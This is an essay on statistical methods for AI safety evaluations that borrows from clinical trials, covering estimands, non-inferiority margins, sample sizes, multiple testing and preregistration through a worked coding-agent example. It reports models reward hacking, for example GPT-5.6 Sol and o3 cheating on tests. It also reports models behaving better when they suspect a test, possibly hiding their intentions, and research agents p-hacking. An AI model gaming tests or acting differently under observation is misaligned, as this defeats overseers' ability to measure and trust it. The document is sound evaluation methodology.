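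Leaving the runs out is a way of selecting them by something the model did, so it is not a neutral compromise. It also does not correspond to any of the five strategies, and it left METR with no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. Long tasks were already scarce. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

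METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, and it did not expect Sol to make fully automated AI research possible. METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers.

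The choice of rule can also change how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of Opus. GPT-5.4 may be an earlier case. The news site gentic.news reported, secondhand, that its horizon was 5.7 hours with cheating counted as failure and 13 hours with cheating counted as success, compared with about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If those figures are right, GPT-5.4 is either well behind Opus or slightly ahead of it, depending on the rule.

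All these estimates depend on finding the cheating, because a cheating run that nobody flags counts as a success. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 on research tasks in 2025, it read the runs with unusually high scores by hand (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). This is an efficient way to find cheating that inflated the score, but it can miss failed attempts, so it is less suited to measuring how often a model tries to cheat.

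METR also leaves out some human runs. It usually estimates how long a task takes a person by averaging successful attempts, so failed attempts do not affect the estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation. Leaving out failed attempts therefore matters less for following the trend than for determining whether a model has passed a fixed threshold.

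A tester who wants to know what a model can do honestly could try to prevent cheating instead of dealing with it afterwards. In a one-week project that BlueDot published, a participant asked o3 to speed up the training of a model, and o3 cheated in all ten runs. Telling it explicitly that it had to do the training and could not copy a reference model made no difference. Adding a line that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification cut the cheating to three runs in ten. This is a single task with an AI judge, but the drop is large for such a small change in the prompt. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat.

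The warning changes the treatment, so the result applies to a model that has been warned. If customers' prompts don't contain such a warning, the company should also report the cheating rate without it. That rate is itself a safety finding. A developer who counts cheating only as failure could present a low capability score as reassuring, even though the score is low partly because the model broke the rules.

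### Suspicion of a test

In 100 of the company's sessions, the agent said it might be under test and then behaved well. It may have behaved well because of that suspicion, or it may have done so anyway. The company wants to know the violation rate in real use, where there is no test to suspect, so it needs a hypothetical strategy.

Dropping the 100 sessions does not answer that question, because the 6.7% rate describes only the sessions in which the agent neither refused nor voiced suspicion. If the 100 sessions would have had the same violation rate without the suspicion, they would add about seven violations, for an overall rate of 5.7%. But that assumption is doubtful, because a scenario that looks staged often contains a strong temptation planted by the designer. The overall rate could be anywhere from 5.0%, if none of the 100 sessions would have contained a violation, to 15%, if all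 of them would have. The records of these sessions cannot narrow that range, so the company needs another experiment.

Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind for its September 2025 system card on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers identified patterns of activity inside the model associated with recognising a scenario as fake or as a test, then suppressed those patterns during alignment tests. In some cases the model misbehaved more often than it had without the suppression, although generally no more often than Anthropic's earlier models. At least part of its good behaviour in the ordinary tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising them as tests.

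This is a hypothetical strategy that uses an experiment where a trial investigator would need statistical assumptions. The imagined scenario is a model that sees the same suspicious details but is less able to recognise what they mean. This differs somewhat from real use, where the details would be absent. Interfering with a model's internal activity may also disturb its judgement in other ways, so a tester should suppress some unrelated patterns for comparison. If that increases misbehaviour just as much, reduced test awareness is probably not the cause.

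The other approach is to remove the clues, as OpenAI did by replaying real conversations. For the coding agent, the company could copy real projects with their full history instead of writing small artificial ones. It could then compare the violation rates on the two kinds of project, if the jobs were otherwise alike.

Both the count of 100 and any rule for dropping sessions depend on the agent stating its suspicion. If later training made the agent state suspicion in only 10 sessions, with no other change in behaviour, the rate after dropping refusals and suspicious sessions would fall from 6.7% to 6.0%. The agent would look safer only because it had become less open. METR, which could read Sol's raw reasoning, observed substantial reasoning about the test environment. It credits OpenAI with not training the model against its written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on a model to hide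 its intentions. METR was also somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse too. METR might become more worried if future models showed far fewer such problems, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

### Where the trial categories fit badly

In a test of whether a model complies with harmful requests, a refusal is a good result. ICH treats events such as death as intercurrent only when they are not already part of the variable. By the same rule, a refusal is part of the outcome in the compliance test but an intercurrent event in a test of what an agent does to customers' files. An evaluator who applies the second test's rule for refusals to the first may exclude the good results.

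Cheating causes a different problem. ICH suggests that a treatment policy estimand may be the more acceptable choice when investigators cannot agree on a reliable way to estimate the alternatives, because it uses the outcomes as they were measured. This works in a diabetes trial because rescue medication does lower the patient's blood sugar. It doesn't work when a model steals the expected answer, because the score goes up without the work being done. Applying the treatment policy strategy to Sol produces the 270 hours.

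A model's suspicion that it is being tested barely fits the definition of an intercurrent event. Intercurrent events happen after treatment has started, and ICH expects most of them to happen in ordinary practice too. A model may recognise a test from the first line of the prompt, which the tester wrote, before it has done anything. The company may do better to treat widespread suspicion as a fault in its test inputs, like attacks that are cruder than real ones, and rewrite the scenarios that cause it.

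Someone evaluating an AI model can repair a flaw that the model exploited and run the task again. Unless the model finds another flaw, the new run shows directly what it would have done without the first one. In clinical trials, by contrast, estimates for hypothetical scenarios and principal strata usually rest on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

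## Writing the statistical analysis plan

The coding-agent company has settled what it wants to know, which sessions the answer is about, and how refusals and crashes count. It still has to decide how many sessions to run and what result would persuade it to release the new version. If it waits until the results are in, its engineers can stop testing when the numbers look good, or decide afterwards that a small increase in damage is acceptable. The statistical analysis plan therefore has to settle:

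- **Sample size:** how many sessions each version runs, and how small a difference that number can reveal.
- **Unit of analysis:** whether the company counts sessions, actions, customers or attack goals.
- **Clustering:** how to treat sessions that resemble each other because they share a customer or an attack pattern.
- **Repeated runs:** how often to run the same session, and how to combine the results.
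- **Uncertainty:** how to calculate the interval around the estimate.
- **Number of tests:** which test decides, and what the company does with the others.
- **Stopping rule:** when testing ends, and who may look before then.
- **Decisions:** which results lead to a release, and which do not.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

Suppose the company runs 2,000 sessions with each version and finds four failures with the old one and six with the new one. The difference is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the new version is as safe as the old. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to +0.4 percentage points. The old version failed in 0.2% of sessions, so the data are consistent with a new version that fails three times as often. A smaller test would have been even less likely to find a significant difference, so a company that treats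 non-significance as reassurance has an incentive to test less.

A safety claim has to rule out harm of a stated size. To compare a new version with an old one, the company needs a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening it would accept. It can call the new version acceptable only if the whole interval for the difference lies below that margin. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a medical example, the CAP-IT trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The investigators set a margin of 8 percentage points. The difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9. Because the whole interval was below 8, they could conclude that the reduced treatment was not unacceptably worse.

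In the scaffolding study, Gringras preregistered a margin of 2 points in either direction. One scaffold lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the margin. Significance alone becomes less informative as samples grow. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that with more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter will be significant.

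A margin that suits one test can be too wide for another. If the coding-agent company used the 2-point margin, it could accept a rise in the failure rate from 0.22% to 2.2%. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on a practical requirement instead of picking a round number. The company might decide that the new version's other benefits justify at most one extra damaged session in 1,000, which gives a margin of 0.1 points.

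The company also has to choose the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could pick one that the interval happens to satisfy. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that use tools, a reviewer suggested a margin of 7 points after the main results were known. All five intervals fell within it, but the margin was chosen late, so the paper labels the analysis exploratory. If a team cannot agree on a margin, it can follow *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* and report the smallest one that the data support. For the 2,000-session test, that margin is the estimated difference plus 1.645 standard errors, or 0.36 points. Readers can then judge whether they would accept it.

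An interval that extends on both sides of the margin doesn't show which side the true value is on. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore allows three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. In its example, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time, but after 50 runs the interval's lower bound is 78.9%, so the verdict is inconclusive. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports "no difference detected" as a separate result and never treats it as evidence that two methods are equivalent.

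### What a clean test shows

If the company promises customers a failure rate below a fixed limit, it needs an upper bound on the new version's own rate. Suppose it runs n independent sessions and sees no failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 sessions with no failures, and each failure raises the number of sessions needed.

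| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Sessions needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7,800 |

The company must choose a row in advance. If it plans for 3,000 sessions, sees one failure and carries on to 4,700, it gets a second chance to pass that the 95% confidence level does not account for.

A test of 3,000 sessions can also fail a good agent. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing the test without a failure. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the company would need about 19,400 sessions and could then allow up to 12 failures. *CORE-RL* (2026), on certifying automated control systems, likewise reports that the number of test runs needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

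*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight published test suites. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in 100 has a 0.5% chance of a clean result, meaning no harmful answers to any of the prompts, but a model that does so one time in 1,000 has a 59% chance. A clean result on AdvBench is therefore good evidence against a 1% failure rate but poor evidence against a 0.1% rate. Even the largest of the eight suites, with 2,100 items, is too small to show that a failure rate is below 0.1%.

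The formula counts independent trials. According to Kaur, an expert who sends 100 probes, each building on the last, has run one trial, not 100. Finding no failures also means little unless the test can detect them. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability and reporting how often the procedure detects it.

### Telling two small rates apart

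Comparing two versions usually takes far more sessions than bounding one. If each version runs on its own random sample, the number of sessions per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With the company's rates of 0.223% and 0.249%, n is about 550,000, or 1.1 million sessions in total. The difference is squared, so halving it would roughly quadruple the number.

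The company can reduce this with stratified sampling, by testing more risky sessions than a uniform sample would contain. The most efficient number of sessions of each kind is proportional to

(share of use) × √[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]

where the two rates are now those for that kind. For the coding agent, this gives 85% ordinary sessions, 14% ambiguous and 1% hostile. Ambiguous sessions get almost three times their share of real use, and hostile ones nine times. The requirement falls to about 430,000 sessions per version.

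This reduces the number of sessions only modestly because ordinary sessions, despite their low failure rates, contribute most of the uncertainty in the overall rate. Sampling risky sessions even more heavily increases the number needed. With the 40%, 30% and 30% split that gave the company a usable estimate for attacks, comparing the overall rates would take about 810,000 sessions per version.

Heavier sampling reduces the number of sessions needed even further when the company can rule out failure in most sessions. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies this idea to software by proving that some of a program's inputs cannot cause a failure and testing only the rest. Suppose that in 80% of the agent's sessions, everything the agent can reach can be restored from a backup and the agent cannot stop any running job. By the company's definition, those sessions cannot contain a destructive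 action. All the failures would then be in the remaining 20%, where the failure rates are five times the overall rates. By testing only those sessions, the company could compare the versions with about 110,000 sessions each, and could show an overall rate below 0.1% with 600 clean sessions instead of 3,000. All this depends on the backups, and a single project wrongly believed to be backed up would undermine the claim.

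Running both versions on copies of the same sessions also reduces the number of sessions needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each item instead of comparing two averages, because models tend to do badly on the same items. If the new version also fails in half of the sessions where the old version fails, the company needs about 290,000 pairs of sessions instead of two separate samples of 550,000.

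Changing the question reduces the required sample size the most. If the company would accept either version when they differ only slightly, it does not need to know which is worse. With a margin of 0.1 points, it only has to show that the new version is less than 0.1 points worse. The same formula applies, with the distance between the true difference and the margin in the denominator.

| What the company wants to show | Sessions in proportion to use | Risky sessions sampled more heavily |
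|---|---|---|
| The two versions differ | 550,000 per version | 430,000 per version |
| The new version is less than 0.1 points worse | 67,000 per version | 53,000 per version |

The margin must still be well above the difference the company expects. Halving the margin to 0.05 points would raise the last figure from 53,000 to about 510,000, because the expected difference of 0.026 points would be about half of the margin.

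### Clusters, repeated runs and error bars

All these numbers assume independent sessions. If one customer's unusual setup causes the agent to delete files, ten sessions from that customer may contain ten failures with a single cause. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of sessions per customer and ρ measures how similar they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten sessions per customer and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the company needs almost twice as many sessions. Miller found a larger effect on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Taking the shared passages into account made the standard error three times as large.

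Repeating a session adds less information than running a new one, because it reduces the uncertainty from the agent's own inconsistency but not from differences between sessions. Repeats are useful when new items are scarce. In Miller's example with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Miller advises against lowering the model's randomness setting to get steadier answers, since this changes the behaviour under test.

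Repeated runs also show whether an agent always fails the same few tasks or fails different ones each time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends running every task several times and reporting how severe the failures are. The Princeton researchers use five runs themselves. The NIST draft covers the analysis and reporting of results, but following it would be voluntary.

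When an evaluation runs each item more than once, the analysis must distinguish the rate per item from the rate per response. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot convert the published rate per prompt into a rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

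The method for calculating the interval matters most when failures are rare. The usual standard error of a rate is √[p(1 − p)/n]. If the company sees no failures, this formula gives zero, which would imply certainty that the agent never fails. An exact method, such as the one behind the 3/n rule, avoids this. Published intervals may often be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation procedures report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, a "95%" interval contains the true value only about 67% of the time.

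### How many tests, and which one decides

The more outcomes a company tests, the more likely a false alarm becomes. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result must have a p-value of 0.25% or less to count as significant. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real effects, because it applies that strict threshold only to the strongest result and relaxes it step by step for the others. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, applies Holm's method to every comparison users run, including any they might prefer to leave out.

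Both methods reduce false alarms but make real effects harder to detect. That tradeoff is sensible for a researcher looking for discoveries, but a safety tester may regard a missed danger as the worse error. The tradeoff became the subject of a public dispute in January 2024, over a study of whether GPT-4 could help people create a biological threat.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports results for 100 participants, 50 of them biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 of them students. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well, making four groups of 25. The biologists with GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone wrote answers to five research tasks, one for each stage from the initial idea to the release of the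 agent. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored each answer for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for biologists and 0.25 for students. OpenAI tested every measure on every task in both groups, and none of the differences was significant after a Bonferroni correction. It concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, with no adjustment for multiple tests.

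The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that the correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis. This study had an obvious hypothesis, that access to a language model makes people more accurate. He also argued that such small groups could not show the absence of an effect, and called for a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test. Walsh (2024) reviewed the dispute in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and identified the correction as the main point of contention. A RAND Corporation study had also found no significant effect, but it too was small, with 15 teams of three.

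The arithmetic supports the complaint about sample size. With 25 people per group, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests. If the correction covered all of them, each test had to be significant at the 0.1% level, and the detectable difference rose to about 1.1 standard deviations. Marcus notes that on one task, four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached the score that OpenAI treated as concerning, against one of the 25 without it. A rough 95% interval for that difference runs from −4 to +28 percentage points, so the data do not support the low upper bound that "at most" implies.

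However, the footnote does not prove that GPT-4 helped. Choosing total accuracy after learning that it would be significant also uses a researcher degree of freedom. Marcus also compares the biologists' better results on all five tasks to five coin flips all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. This exaggerates the evidence, because the same people did all five tasks. Naming total accuracy as the primary outcome before the study would have removed the need for most of the correction and prevented suspicion of cherry-picking.

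OpenAI pointed out that standard statistical methods guard against false positives, although false negatives may do much more harm in a test meant to give warning. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) apply this point to studies of uplift, the improvement that AI brings over other tools. They suggest a sample large enough for 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern, such as a fivefold increase. They also favour lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, with both raw and corrected results reported, and equivalence tests to support any claim of no effect. If 4% of the people without AI reached a dangerous score, detecting a fivefold increase with 95% power would take about 100 people per group, four times as many as OpenAI had.

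The 2024 result is now only of historical interest. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level for biology. OpenAI later classified ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological capability, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. Researchers have also moved from studying written answers to studying practical work, in a laboratory trial that began in 2025.

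Whether the company needs to correct for multiple tests of the coding agent depends on what the tests are for. If the new version must pass several tests before release, no correction is needed, since an additional requirement cannot make it easier for an unsafe version to pass. The company does need a correction if passing any one of ten tests would be enough to claim an improvement. When the tests are meant to catch warning signs, the company can leave the results uncorrected and repeat any worrying test on fresh sessions. This wastes some reruns but does not hide a real problem.

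### Looking at the results before the end

Stopping a test as soon as its results become significant raises the false-alarm rate, and testers may be tempted to do this because AI tests produce results continuously. If a tester checks up to ten times at equal intervals, the rate rises from 5% to about 19%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that with continuous checking and no time limit, a false alarm is certain to happen eventually.

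They use an e-process, a method that stays valid however often the tester checks the results. It works like a bet in which the company starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is at least 0.1%. If that claim is true, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check the results after every session and reject the claim as soon as the stake reaches 20. *CELEUS* (2026) states the general rule, which is to reject when the stake reaches 1/α for an error rate of α.

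Suppose the company bets that the true rate is 0.02%. Each clean session multiplies the stake by 0.9998/0.999, and each failure multiplies it by 0.0002/0.001, or one fifth. The stake reaches 20 after 3,743 clean sessions, compared with the 2,995 needed in a fixed-length test, and each failure adds about 2,000 sessions. A test that lets the company look at the results at any time therefore needs about 25% more sessions if there are no failures, but unlike the fixed-length test, it can continue after a failure.

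Zhou and colleagues apply e-processes to audits in which testers choose each case based on earlier results. Sometimes as few as 20 observations are enough for such an audit to show that a system has a serious weakness. The audit cannot estimate the average failure rate, because the testers seek out difficult cases. If they find no serious weakness, that is reassuring only to the extent that they searched thoroughly.

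*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once the estimate is precise enough. In nine trial evaluations of about 2,000 runs each, it would have cut between 57% and 97% of the runs while changing the scores by 0.6 percentage points on average. The tool requires items in random order. The user chooses how narrow the interval around the estimate must be, and the trials used 5 percentage points. When the estimated rate is below 1%, the tool by default multiplies the interval's width by five before checking it, so the same setting would require an interval narrower than 1 point. That is still too wide for the coding agent, because 1 point is four times the failure rate the company is trying to measure. The company would have to choose a much stricter setting.

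Under a simpler rule, the company can also look at the results early, but can act on them only by stopping the test and keeping the old version. An early look under this rule cannot increase the chance of releasing an unsafe version.

### A one-page plan for the coding agent

The numbers are invented, like those in the rest of the example.

| Item | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| **Primary outcome** | The share of sessions with at least one unapproved destructive action, new version minus old, for customers' sessions with write access in the three months after release |
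| **Margin** | +0.10 percentage points, or one additional damaged session in 1,000 |
| **Sample** | 66,000 sessions: 56,000 ordinary, 8,800 ambiguous and 1,200 hostile, with no more than two from any customer or attack pattern. Both versions run a copy of each session once |
| **Weights** | 95%, 4.9% and 0.1%, from use between June and August 2026 |
| **Power** | 84% if the new version is 0.026 points worse, with a design effect of 1.1 and no allowance for the benefit of pairing |
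| **Special cases** | A refusal counts as a session without damage. A crash or timeout counts as the session stood. We rerun sessions that our own equipment interrupted. Sessions in which the agent suspects a test stay in |
| **Judging** | A program lists destructive changes, and an AI judge decides whether the customer approved them. Reviewers who do not know the version check every change judged unapproved and 500 judged approved |
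| **Positive control** | Before the test, we stage 100 sessions with unapproved damage. If the program and judge miss more than two, we repair them first |
| **Analysis** | Weighted difference with a 95% interval, calculated by resampling whole customers and attack patterns and keeping each pair of runs together |
| **Sensitivity** | Repeat the analysis with hostile sessions at 0.05% and 0.5% of use |
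| **Second requirement** | The 95% interval must also show that the new version completes no more than 1 percentage point fewer tasks. It must pass both tests, so we apply no correction |
| **Other tests** | Each kind of session separately, and attack success within 5 attempts for direct requests and 200 for planted instructions. Any sign of worsening leads to a second test on fresh sessions. We claim an improvement only after Holm's correction |
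| **Early looks** | After every 10,000 sessions. They can only stop the test and keep the old version |
| **Release** | The upper end of the interval is below +0.10, and the second requirement is met |
| **Keep the old version** | Any other result. If the interval includes +0.10, we call the test inconclusive. Another attempt needs a new plan and fresh sessions, and we report both results |
| **Wording** | After a pass, we say "less than 0.1 percentage points worse". We say "less often than the old version" only if the whole interval is below zero |

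## Registering a plan when the model can be run at any time

The coding-agent company's one-page plan reassures outsiders only if they can tell that the company wrote it before seeing the results. A drug company can show this fairly easily, because a trial registered before the first patient enrols has no data yet. The coding-agent company, however, can test its new version in an afternoon once it is trained. Its engineers could run the whole evaluation, keep the variant that gives the best result and file the plan the next morning. Even a genuine filing date would therefore be very little evidence that the plan came before the results.

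Horton and colleagues, who use language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments, wrote that when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it. Vaccaro quotes them but argues that registration has to limit how many variants a researcher can try when cost no longer does. Researchers who pool published studies can also reanalyse the literature as often as they like, and they now have registries. Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

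### How much room there is to search

Vaccaro designed the anchoring experiment mentioned at the start to measure that room. Vaccaro asked nine models from three families five estimation questions, mentioning a number beforehand. The experiment also varied how far off that number was (three levels), how the prompt introduced it (three ways), the system prompt (three versions) and the treatment of outliers (two rules), which makes 2,430 combinations in all. On the index used, 0 means the number had no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the number, to above 1.

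A researcher could pick three models that happen to agree and present their agreement as a robustness check. If the researcher reported the full grid instead, it would be a useful finding about when models anchor, because every choice except the outlier rule changes the experiment itself.

Vaccaro's registration template asks researchers to commit to:

- **Models:** the exact version, the date of access, the randomness settings, the token limits and the number of retries.
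- **Prompts:** the full text, including the instructions to any AI judge.
- **Odd outputs:** what happens to refusals, malformed answers and cases the judge cannot decide.
- **Analysis:** the primary outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule, with exploratory analyses marked as such.
- **Variants:** every model, prompt and setting in a robustness check, all of which the researcher must then report.
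- **Earlier runs:** how many prompts the researcher tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses.
- **Attestation:** a statement that data collection has not begun.

The entry on earlier runs has no close counterpart in a drug trial. Trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is not cheating, but readers need to know about it, because the chosen prompt may be the one that happened to give the expected answer. Publishing the code does not replace this entry, because other people can rerun the final experiment without learning what came before it. The template also allows staged designs, in which the researcher specifies in advance how pilot results will change the experiment, such as by switching to harder items from a backup set if pilot accuracy is above 90%.

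Gringras's scaffolding study shows how to register variants. Its main robustness check covered 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and rules for unreadable answers, and a separate exploratory check covered 384. Changing the scoring method alone could create or reverse an apparent effect of scaffolding on safety.

Software can enforce part of such a plan. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locks the predictions, pass criteria, prompts and judging scripts for each test in one file before the main run. Locking the criteria matters because those written in ordinary language are easy to reword later, and "harmful" in a safety evaluation would be as easy to stretch as the criteria in a physics test. After every call, the software checks which model replied and stops if it was not the registered model.

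Vaccaro accepts that none of this prevents lying, though a false statement on the record is riskier than silence. An evaluator could support their statement by publishing the model provider's usage records, which show how many calls the account made before the registration date. The records would not include calls made from a different account.

### Waiting for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a protocol that does not depend on the researcher's account of earlier runs. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Their protocol has four steps:

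1. Develop the procedure on current models, with as much trial and error as it takes.
2. Register the prompts, settings and analysis, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model.

The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It might name the model families, a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score, and cover what happens if a company launches a new family.

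To test the protocol, Thomas and colleagues needed questions with known answers, so that any effect a researcher found would be false. In the first task, a model labels 100 peer reviews as written by a person or by AI. The reviews date from 2020, before public chatbots, so the true share of AI-written reviews should be 0%. In the second task, a model reads 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picks the day with fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, and the second day had fewer calories in about 50% of the pairs.

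They then imagined a researcher who wants to find AI-written reviews, or a diet that works. They tried 11 configurations, which differed in wording, examples, randomness and whether the model saw items one at a time or in batches of ten. Some nudged the model, for instance by saying that polished or generic wording can be a sign of AI. They ran them all on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and checked whether each configuration that produced a false effect on one model did so again on the next model released.

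| Task | True value | Counted as a false effect | Cases found | Cases that failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 0% | 3% or more | 23 | 17 (73.9%) |
| Food diaries | 50% | 53% or more | 44 | 32 (72.7%) |

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, after working with 14 models, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, was released six days later. Seven configurations had produced a false effect on GPT-5.4, the latest model before registration, and six of them did not produce one on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for that share is wide, from about 49% to 97%. Thomas and colleagues disclose that GPT-5.4 was not on their registered list of pilot models. This does not weaken the result, because all five configurations that had produced a false effect on GPT-5.3 also did not produce one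 on Grok 4.20.

The 53% bar is low. A model that guessed at random would reach it on 100 diary pairs about 31% of the time, and a conventional significance test would require 59%, so many of the 44 false effects may have been luck. In the diaries, finding a configuration that "worked" on the old model gave the researcher almost no advantage on the next. Of the valid results that followed a false effect on the previous model, 27% were over the bar, compared with 24% of all valid results. In the peer reviews it gave some advantage, with 26% over the bar compared with 12% overall. The protocol removes most of what the researcher gains by searching, but false findings will still be common if the bar is low.

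The protection was somewhat weaker when the imagined researcher chose the configuration strategically, but it still blocked at least 60% of the false effects. When Thomas and colleagues planted real differences in the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a repeat on the same model did. The median wait for a new model was about ten days. Waiting without registering a plan would not have helped, because four of the six later models also gave a false effect under at least one configuration.

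A researcher could still register many configurations in private and report only the one that worked. AsPredicted makes this harder by blocking near-duplicate filings, and the Open Science Framework (OSF) does so by making every registration public after an embargo. Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems built to do research on their own often p-hack without being told to, so an evaluator who hands the analysis to an agent should register what the agent may try.

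### Locking a safety evaluation before the candidate exists

Both of these tasks use the model as an instrument to test a claim about reviews or diets, so any competent model would work. A safety evaluation usually tests a claim about the model itself, so testing a later model cannot confirm the claim. If one model deceives users in a test and its successor does not, the finding about the first model may still be correct, because the developer may have fixed the problem in between.

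The protocol does fit the AI judge, because the judge is an instrument. An evaluator could register the judging instructions and then use the first eligible judge released afterwards, provided it passes an accuracy check set in advance.

A developer can also use the idea for its own next model by locking the evaluation before the release candidate exists. The coding-agent company could file its plan while the new version is still in training, after piloting everything on the old version. Nobody could then have chosen the margin or the judge to suit the candidate's results. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did something similar when they registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking on OSF before its release.

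But the developer, unlike an outside researcher waiting for the next model, decides what counts as the candidate. Training produces many checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and the developer could test ten and call the best one the candidate. The plan should therefore define the candidate, for example as the first checkpoint to pass the developer's capability tests. Any later checkpoint would count as a second attempt, and the developer would report both.

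### Where registration falls in the work

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a full protocol for AI evaluations, aimed mainly at small and medium-sized teams. The protocol has six phases, with registrations at the end of the third and sixth.

| Phase | What the evaluator does | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | States the purpose, the system under test and the criteria for success | Should the new version become the default? |
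| 2. Evaluation design | Chooses the methods and specifies the analysis | Paired sessions, a program plus a judge, a weighted difference |
| 3. Project plan | Writes the plan and **registers it (step 3.2)** | The one-page plan |
| 4. Data collection | Sets up the test, runs pilots, then collects and cleans the full data | The positive control, then the main run |
| 5. Data analysis | Explores the data, runs the planned analysis and checks its assumptions | The interval against the margin |
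| 6. Conclusions and review | Draws conclusions and **completes the registration (step 6.4)** | The decision, the report and the list of deviations |

Pilots come after the first registration, so any resulting change to the registered plan is visible. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme, records whether a verifiable, dated plan existed even earlier, before anyone built the evaluation. Such a plan would also cover the choice of tasks, which a developer can otherwise make with a particular model in mind.

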